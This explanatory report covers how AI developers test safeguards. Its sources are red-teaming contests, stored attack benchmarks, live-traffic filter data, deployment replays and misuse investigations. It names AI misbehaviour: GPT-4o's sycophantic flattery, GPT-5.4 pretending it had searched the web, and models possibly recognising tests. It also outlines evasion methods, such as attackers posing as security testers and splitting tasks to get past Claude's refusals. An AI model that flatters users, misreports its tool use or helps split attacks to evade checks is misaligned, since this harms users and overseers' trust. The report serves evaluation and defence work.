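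More capable models weren't reliably more robust. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break. In the later contest, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong negative correlation and none. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable ones, from 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5 to 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

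The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the relaunch that October, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Participants attacked agents running in the software that companies deploy. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models in the public contests now have their guardrails on. Results from such contests should be more useful for choosing whole sets of safeguards than those from the contest without filters.

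### How scoring rules steer contestants

Contestants look for whatever the rules reward. For example, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge of their contest, though a criminal has little reason to care about a prompt's length.

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge shows the effect in more detail. Some teams built coding assistants that were supposed to refuse help with cyberattacks, and others built programs to attack them. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina et al., 2025) describes an attacking program from NOVA University Lisbon. The program could score if human judges accepted a conversation as a successful attack, or if a static analysis tool, which checks code for flaws without running it, flagged the code the assistant had written.

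In the second tournament, RedTWIZ held 200 conversations with each of five assistants and had a success rate of 34.93%, the second highest of any team. The tool alone accounted for 28.7 of those percentage points. Against one assistant, the tool accepted 60 of the 200 conversations and the human judges accepted none.

RedTWIZ had scored 27.83% in the first tournament, with only 10.8 points from the tool. If human judges supplied the rest in both tournaments, their contribution fell from about 17 points to about 6 while the total score rose. The team placed near the top even though human judges may have found its program less successful than before. The assistants also changed between tournaments, so the scoring rules may not be the only reason for the shift.

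RedTWIZ was designed to follow its score. Before each conversation, it calculated a value for every type of attack and chose the highest:

value = success rate so far + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of conversations, and nᵢ is the number that used this type of attack. The constant c, which the team set to 2 in its tests, controls how much the program experiments. Suppose that after 100 conversations one type has succeeded in 5 of 10 tries and another in 30 of 60. Both succeeded half the time, but the less tested type gets a value of about 1.86 and the other about 1.05, so the program tries the less tested type again. As it gathers more evidence, it spends more of its conversations on the types that succeed most often.

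The program received feedback on which attacks had succeeded from AI judges built by the team. The team had trained and tested these judges partly on labels from static analysis, so the program could learn to favour attacks that the static analysis tool would count as successful. Against the weakest assistant, it used one type of attack 73 times, with a success rate of 67% according to the tool but 10% according to the human judges. It used another type 48 times, with rates of 35% according to the tool and 31% according to the human judges. If only human judges had awarded points, the less used type would have been the better choice.

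The tool's findings may still matter, because flawed code can do damage. But an assistant that writes careless code has a different problem from one that helps people write malware. Counting both in one success rate makes it hard to tell which assistant has better safeguards against misuse.

The defending teams also adapted to the organisers' materials, which included a set of harmless example requests. After the third tournament, Horal and colleagues found that four of the five assistants often refused harmless opening messages in an unfamiliar style, while most of them readily accepted messages resembling the examples. They attribute this to overfitting. A team that measured false positives on the supplied examples would have missed the problem.

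### Who takes part and who gets the findings

| | OpenAI's biology bounties | Gray Swan's public contests |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | People OpenAI invites or accepts | Anyone |
| What earns the most | A single method that works on every question | Many successes, speed and first breaks (2025 contest) |
| Who receives the attacks | OpenAI | Model developers and government institutes |
| What the public learns | Rules and rewards | Success rates, common strategies and a few attacks |

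Open entry can attract people whom a selection process would overlook. The top performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might not have looked promising on an application asking for experience in AI or biology. But opening a biology bounty to everyone could help a malicious person find a way to get dangerous answers. Hijacking a simulated shopping agent harms nobody, so Gray Swan can be less selective about whom it admits.

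A few people can strongly affect the results of an open contest. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of those families each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part, the models might have looked considerably safer.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar spread of skill in a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of those, 98% solved the easiest challenge and 34% the hardest. Counting only people who solved something makes the challenges look easier than they were. As a share of everyone who registered, the figures are 42% and 15%, though many of the people who solved nothing may never have tried.

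Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A lower success rate in a later contest could therefore mean that the models have improved or that the best attackers have left. Repeating some of the old scenarios with an unchanged older model would help distinguish the two. If attackers also had less success against the old model, the lower rate would probably be due to the attackers.

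The 2025 contest paid an average of less than $3 per successful attack, while OpenAI now offers $50,000 for one universal jailbreak. A large number of cheap successes is good for comparing models statistically and training new defences. A large reward for a rare success is better suited to finding out whether a severe weakness exists, although OpenAI's secrecy means only the company learns the answer.

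Gray Swan also keeps most attacks private, but it doesn't leave developers to judge their own models alone. After the contest with 13 models, it gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. It gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It published 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any of the closed models. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its security measurements. OpenAI could similarly let a government institute check the results of its biology bounties without making any jailbreaks public.

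### When a contest becomes a stored test

Gray Swan also uses successful attacks from its contests to build benchmarks. It selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, after a stricter AI judge filtered out doubtful ones. Most of the 19 models it then tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. The contest with 13 models supplied a second set of 2,679 attacks.

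Gray Swan used the second set to test Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in that contest. Of those attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Storing attacks also makes grading mistakes easier to correct. *Gray Swan*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that Anthropic and the company Gray Swan found and fixed grading problems in ART.

Once the attacks are stored, though, they become a static test, and Andy Zou of Gray Swan warned in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that good scores on such tests can create a false sense of security. Repeating attempts is only a partial remedy. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in 100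 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others. An attacker who could change approach might have succeeded in more of them.

The mix of stored attacks also affects the scores. Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so models that broke in more scenarios supplied more of the set. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5. A new model that fell to all 44 and blocked the rest would have an attack success rate of just 1.6%. The ranking of the weaker models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the contest, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini on the stored attacks. Such a test would be more informative if it reported one score for attacks that had beaten strong models and another for attacks that had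 beaten weak ones.

Developers can also train on the attacks they receive. Attacks on a company's current model are likely to be the most useful for improving its next one, but the next model will also be tested on them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, another summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that single attempts on ART succeed 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. These models may well be much harder to hijack, or they may have learned to recognise the stored attacks.

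In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reports that hand-written versions of known attacks failed in all 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 working in a web browser. In a separate test of coding agents, other hand-written attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban argues that developers have strengthened their models mainly for browsing, where attacks have concentrated. A company that chose its safeguards by the browser test would have missed the weakness in coding.

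Each new round of a contest can show how much less informative a stored test has become, much as hidden techniques could for FAR.AI's catalogue. If the stored attacks' success rate falls to nearly zero on a new model, but contestants break that model as often as they broke its predecessor, the developer should stop using the stored test to choose safeguards.

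## Live traffic and user feedback: what deployment data can measure

Contestants and bounty hunters try to break a safeguard, but most people who use an AI model don't, so a developer also needs to know how often the safeguard gets in the way of ordinary use. Shadow deployment measures this without disrupting users, because the filter runs on live traffic but blocks nothing.

### A month of shadow deployment

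Anthropic ran the production version of its Constitutional Classifiers this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic says both increases made that version less practical to deploy.

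The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement over the old one. Anthropic's updated version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement came before the redesigns. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since 0.38% is a rise in refusals and 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged.

The production design that Anthropic chose refused 0.050% of production traffic, more than two other newer designs, the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the two-stage design (0.036%). Anthropic accepted about 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests in return for an eightfold cut in computation. It had used traffic figures to rule out the first prototype, which blocked 44% of requests, but once every candidate refused fewer than one request in a thousand, computation mattered more.

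Live traffic gives precise refusal rates because there is so much of it. If a filter flags 500 requests in a million, chance would typically move that count by about 22 (the square root of 500), so a filter that flags 360 in a million almost certainly has a different underlying rate. The main uncertainty is whether the traffic was the same, since Anthropic compared the four designs by their refusals in the first week after each went live, and users may have been asking for different things in those weeks.

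Stored conversations are a poor substitute for live traffic when measuring how often a safeguard refuses. Anthropic set the thresholds of the old design and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On production traffic, the old design refused almost twice as often as the exchange classifier, a difference that WildChat alone would not have shown.

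### Why the flag rate says little about missed attacks

Suppose that a million exchanges include ten real attacks, and that a developer tries two filters on them.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 491 | 491 |
| Attacks caught | 9 | 1 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 492 |
| Flag rate | 0.0500% | 0.0492% |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 9 |

Filter B misses nine times as many attacks as filter A, but their flag rates differ by eight exchanges in a million, which is well within normal variation.

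If staff read everything that filters A and B flagged and found nine real attacks among A's flags and one among B's, this would show that A is better than B, provided that both ran on the same traffic. It wouldn't show how many attacks got past both. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of B's nine misses, reviewers would have to read about 280,000 of the unflagged exchanges, chosen at random. Even then, they might not recognise the attack, since a good disguise can fool a reviewer as well as a filter.

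Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the technical paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference hardly changes the number if attacks are as rare as in the example. Neither version shows how many attacks the system caught or missed that month.

Users' complaints are just as lopsided. A biologist whose question is blocked may well complain, as many did about Claude Fable 5, but nobody reports that the model helped them build a weapon. A developer who adjusts a filter in response to complaints and refusal rates will keep getting reasons to loosen it and very few to tighten it, because a filter that never flagged anything would do best on both measures.

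A developer can start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and the company plans to reduce the inconvenience to honest users as it learns from real-world use. It also runs automated red-teaming continuously after release. This testing is essential because OpenAI can learn from traffic which blocks annoyed people, but not which relaxed rule let an attacker through.

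### The model that users liked too much

Another weakness of user ratings is that a developer can raise them without improving the product. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update affected the model's manner, not a filter against misuse, but it is the best-documented case of a developer choosing a model update based on live feedback and regretting it.

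OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

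The update did well on most of the stored tests, including the behavioural ones. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the developer gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in A/B tests, and users seemed to like the new version.

Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch to see how it behaves, said OpenAI's update felt slightly off. Several were more worried about the change in tone and style than about flattery, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because of a few people's impressions, and it launched mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it.

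The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. That night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

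This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. People tend to approve of helpful answers, so approval is a reasonable sign of helpfulness, but flattery also raises approval without helping anyone. The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

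OpenAI eventually noticed the problem while monitoring early usage and user feedback, but by then everyone had the update. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone can rate a flattering answer highly and regret acting on it a month later, but the original rating stays in the data.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing, since favourable metrics had outweighed testers' concerns in April. In some cases it would offer a new version to volunteers first. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o, after eight lawsuits alleging that its overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according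 to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

Users' reactions can still help a developer find problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using AI judges to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to work out whether the model had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine and does not train the model to improve users' mood, which avoids repeating the mistake with the ratings.

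This kind of search finds misuse mostly by luck, because a person who gets harmful help is usually satisfied. In one case, the judges found a possible romance scam in which ChatGPT had polished a message asking somebody for a gift card. They noticed it only because the pleas for money in the user's drafts made the user seem distressed.

### Measuring answers to people in distress

OpenAI realised from the GPT-4o episode how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it published figures on how well the model answered people who seemed to be in crisis. These conversations are rare, as attacks are, but people in distress aren't usually trying to get past a filter, so traffic provides better evidence about them than about attackers.

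OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad answers, had outside clinicians review them, and then measured how often ChatGPT's answers in real traffic fell short. They also estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that these estimates could change a lot because such conversations are so rare that a small change in how it detects them has a large effect on the count.

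OpenAI compared the August version of its default model with an update from 3 October, using live traffic and stored tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The last column shows the test scores converted into the same form as the traffic figures.

| Area | Share of messages | Fall in bad answers, live traffic | Bad answers on the stored test | Fall on the stored test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
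| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.01% | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The stored tests showed a larger improvement than live traffic did in two of the three areas. Those two tests were new, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that staff built them around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Choosing prompts this way favours any newer model. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second will score about 90%. Live traffic shows that OpenAI's update was a real improvement, but part of the jump in test scores probably came from how staff chose the prompts.

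The traffic figures are not fully independent either, because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to judge it. As a partial check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these measures shows what happened to the users afterwards.

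OpenAI has relied more on constructed tests for its later work on distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a new safeguard in which short notes carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. In internal tests, safe answers improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might harm someone else. OpenAI didn't report the effect on live traffic.

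### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A filter only has to judge an exchange that already exists, so a developer can test it on live traffic without users noticing. This doesn't work for a new model, because it would have given different answers. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described tests, built from production traffic, that avoid this problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a large trial in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

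The researchers take a conversation between a user and an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, they run the same grader on its real traffic and compare the result with the forecast. They did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

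Models have trouble recognising replayed conversations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Using replayed conversations would therefore make it much harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested.

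Williams and colleagues compared their replay-based forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where all four models had a perfect score, so the test couldn't detect any change.

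A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was slightly more accurate than the replays on average, and more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. The replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison is biased against the simple forecast, which is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

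Some of the forecasts were far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. For replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, and the real rate was 32.1. These figures show that a safeguard can get weaker when the underlying model changes, and that the forecast may not predict the decline. They cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models, so they aren't evidence that the default model lost its gains from October.

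Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have kept every error below a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since improved the software. When it tested how well replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced the known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2. It then forecast about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health answers from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and about 40% more disallowed sexual content. But published forecasts put pressure on a developer only if they can later be shown to be wrong, and OpenAI concedes in the GPT-5.6 system card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the software had changed too much in between.

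OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Filter A's rate of one missed attack in a million exchanges is well below that. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Attackers also can't revise a replayed jailbreak when the new model refuses it. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming.

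### Private data and outside checks

Privacy rules limit what even the developer can study. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. They left out ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and requests from other companies' software. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Anyone planning harm has good reason to choose settings that exclude their conversations, so attacks are probably even rarer in this sample than in the traffic as a whole.

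Outsiders usually can't see this data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free use of ChatGPT models in return for making their conversations public. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates of bad behaviour.

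For ordinary chat, the public data was a rough but useful guide. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The public data was a much worse guide to the behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger. Around two thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent working through a long task.

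Outsiders could use the same public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with 15 models from four developers. Eleven of them also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, and the two rankings of those 11 almost matched. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. They also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri was designed to find.

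Only the developer knows the real rates, so only the developer can measure how far a public test's estimates are from them. Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's errors because they work at OpenAI. They suggest that companies collect newer conversations with users' consent, check them against private traffic and publish them. That would give outsiders a better estimate of how often models misbehave with ordinary users, but people planning an attack are unlikely to volunteer their conversations.

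## Detected misuse and incident records

Developers can also learn how attackers work by investigating real misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ investigators for this and publish reports on some of their cases. The attackers in these reports have real targets and money at stake, conditions a bounty program can't reproduce, but a company learns only about the attackers it catches.

### From a suspicious account to a changed safeguard

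An investigation usually starts when a classifier blocks a request, an account behaves oddly or an outsider sends a tip. Investigators read the account's other activity, look for linked accounts and try to work out who is behind them. The company then bans the accounts, but the safeguard improves only if staff turn what they have learned into a new detection rule or new training examples for a classifier. They should then retest the safeguard to find out whether it would have caught the case sooner, whether it catches variations and how many honest users it now blocks.

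Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved each new stage. By contrast, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which Anthropic published that August, describes an extortion case in which people directed the attack throughout.

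The group got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. It also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, so checking any single request would reveal little. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then the campaign was under way. Claude's exaggerated findings and invented passwords slowed the attackers somewhat.

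Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It says it then improved its cyberattack classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It doesn't report a retest, so outsiders can't tell whether the improved classifiers would have stopped the group on the first day, or at all.

The case did show Anthropic that one obvious warning sign was unreliable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other banned users by counting how many techniques from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks each had used. The group used 30 and the median user 16, but several users whom Anthropic rated low-risk also used more than 30. A rule that flagged accounts for using many techniques would therefore also have flagged people who posed far less danger. The group stood out because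 it had built software that let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for instructions. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect that pattern.

### What the companies say they changed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In four of them, the investigations started and ended in different ways.

| Case | How it came to light | What Anthropic says it did besides banning accounts |
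|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner | Built automated detection of similar behaviour |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Internal investigation | Launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons, after this and other weapons cases |
| Chikungunya virus research at a military institute | A classifier blocked a request | Helped take down the relay networks and passed its findings on to its safeguards teams |
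| Dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas posing as people | Not stated | Shared findings with other AI companies, but named no new safeguard |

Any classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have had trouble catching the dating apps. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was charging people to talk to a machine they thought was human. The Yemeni group also hid the purpose of its software, and it split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

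Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. A benchmark of openly malicious requests would have missed that weakness. So many of these misuse cases involve splitting up the work that an AI developer choosing where to spend money has good reason to improve account monitoring before adding another filter on single requests.

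In biology, the investigations led Anthropic to question whether classifiers alone were enough. It describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. Its biology classifier mostly let them continue, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect a user's intentions in such work, and that only verified users can safely be offered the strongest biological capabilities. It banned the researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and doesn't claim they meant any harm, so these cases are better evidence of the limits of classifiers than of attempted weapon-making.

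In its best-known recent cases, OpenAI banned accounts behind two propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian, in October 2026. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a five on its six-point impact scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted.

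The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. A filter that blocked only propaganda would have missed most of their requests. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with authorities, but neither it nor the other press accounts name a safeguard that OpenAI changed.

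The operators' reports to their superiors are also unreliable evidence of harm, which makes them a poor basis for judging a safeguard. OpenAI couldn't confirm everything in them. The operators also had a motive to exaggerate the damage they had done, and had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for.

In other cases, OpenAI also relied on what outsiders noticed or what users revealed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces its investigation of a Cambodian scam network to a lead from WhatsApp. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user's requests to edit status reports exposed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting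 malicious uses of AI* (2025) that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences, which is plausible but too general to check.

Google describes its changes in similarly broad terms. In February 2026, Google (2026) announced that it had disabled accounts and strengthened its security controls and Gemini models. In May, it reported the first case it had identified of an attacker using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed was developed with AI. Google's security researchers may have prevented a large attack by discovering the exploit first, but their success provides little evidence about which of Gemini's safeguards work. Google's threat reports draw on its investigations of break-ins at other organisations as well as on activity in Gemini.

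### Training on a few examples of a new attack

*Rapid Response* (2024) tests how much a safeguard can learn from the first few examples of an attack. It assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, so a developer should aim to notice each new one and quickly block similar attacks. Its benchmark gives a defence a few examples of each of several jailbreak strategies, then tests it on further attacks of the same kind and on variants it hasn't seen.

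In their best method, a language model first writes many new attacks that resemble the examples, a step the researchers call proliferation. They then train an input classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests. With just one example of each strategy, this cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for the unseen variants. The classifier also blocked a modestly larger share of harmless requests.

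A developer who retested only on close copies of the original attack would think the repair about 16 times as effective as it was against the variants. Even the variants belonged to the same families of attack as the examples, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the repair would hold against a new strategy. Nobody tested the retrained classifier against attackers who adapted to it, either. Anthropic's retraining on old bounty attacks produced a similarly large drop but left the same questions unanswered.

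Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the attack, and the researchers list real-time detection among the unsolved problems. Training a classifier on examples works better for a jailbreak that fits in one prompt than for the espionage group's activity, because a classifier trained on the group's individual requests would also block legitimate security testers. It would need to train on the whole sequence of activity, and the developer may see only one such sequence before the next group uses different methods.

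### Why more detected misuse can mean less harm

A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. Suppose that criminals misuse a model 1,000 times in a year and cause $10,000 of damage each time, or $10 million in total. Investigators detect and record 5% of these cases, or 50. The next year, the developer installs a better classifier and hires more investigators. Criminals succeed only 400 times and do $4 million of damage, but investigators detect and record 25% of the cases, or 100. Recorded incidents have doubled even though harm has fallen by 60%, so a manager who judged the new classifier by the number of recorded incidents would remove it.

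To correct the count, the developer would need to know what share of cases its investigators detect. Staff could stage some misuse without warning the investigators and see how much of it they catch. The developer could also compare two independent sources. Suppose classifiers find 60 cases and outside tips reveal 20, four of which the classifiers had also found. The classifiers therefore caught a fifth of the cases in the tips. If they catch the same share of all cases, there were about 300. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous cases are more likely to appear in both sources.

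Changes in detection can make real trends in misuse hard to identify. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

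The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28, but better detection could explain the whole rise. Even with no change in the real mix of attackers, the ratio would have risen this much if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at finding riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. The 832 accounts also include only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques. Anthropic's safety classifiers supplied part of the risk score, so a change in the classifiers could also have changed the scores.

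Guru and colleagues do have some evidence of a real change. Users asked for more help with tasks that come after a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network, and less help with writing malicious software. But the company had reason to watch for such tasks more closely after the espionage case, so this evidence has the same weakness.

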